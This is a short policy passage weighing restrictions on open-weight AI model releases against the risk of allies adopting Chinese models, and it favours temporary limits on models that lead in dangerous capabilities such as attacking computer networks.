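Restrictions in one country could also lead its companies and allies to use another country's models. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and good enough for many tasks. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. If the United States stopped its own developers from releasing weights, Japan or Singapore would have even more reason to build on Chinese models.

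A restriction's effect depends on what people can still download. If an American model is no better than the best Chinese open-weight model, withholding it denies the PLA almost nothing and leaves allies with one fewer alternative. If it is six months ahead at attacking computer networks, withholding it could give defenders six months to prepare. This favours temporarily restricting particular models that have a clear lead in a dangerous skill, rather than banning open release in general. Such limits would work for longer only if China took part, and the present US-China dialogue does not restrain either country's AI development.
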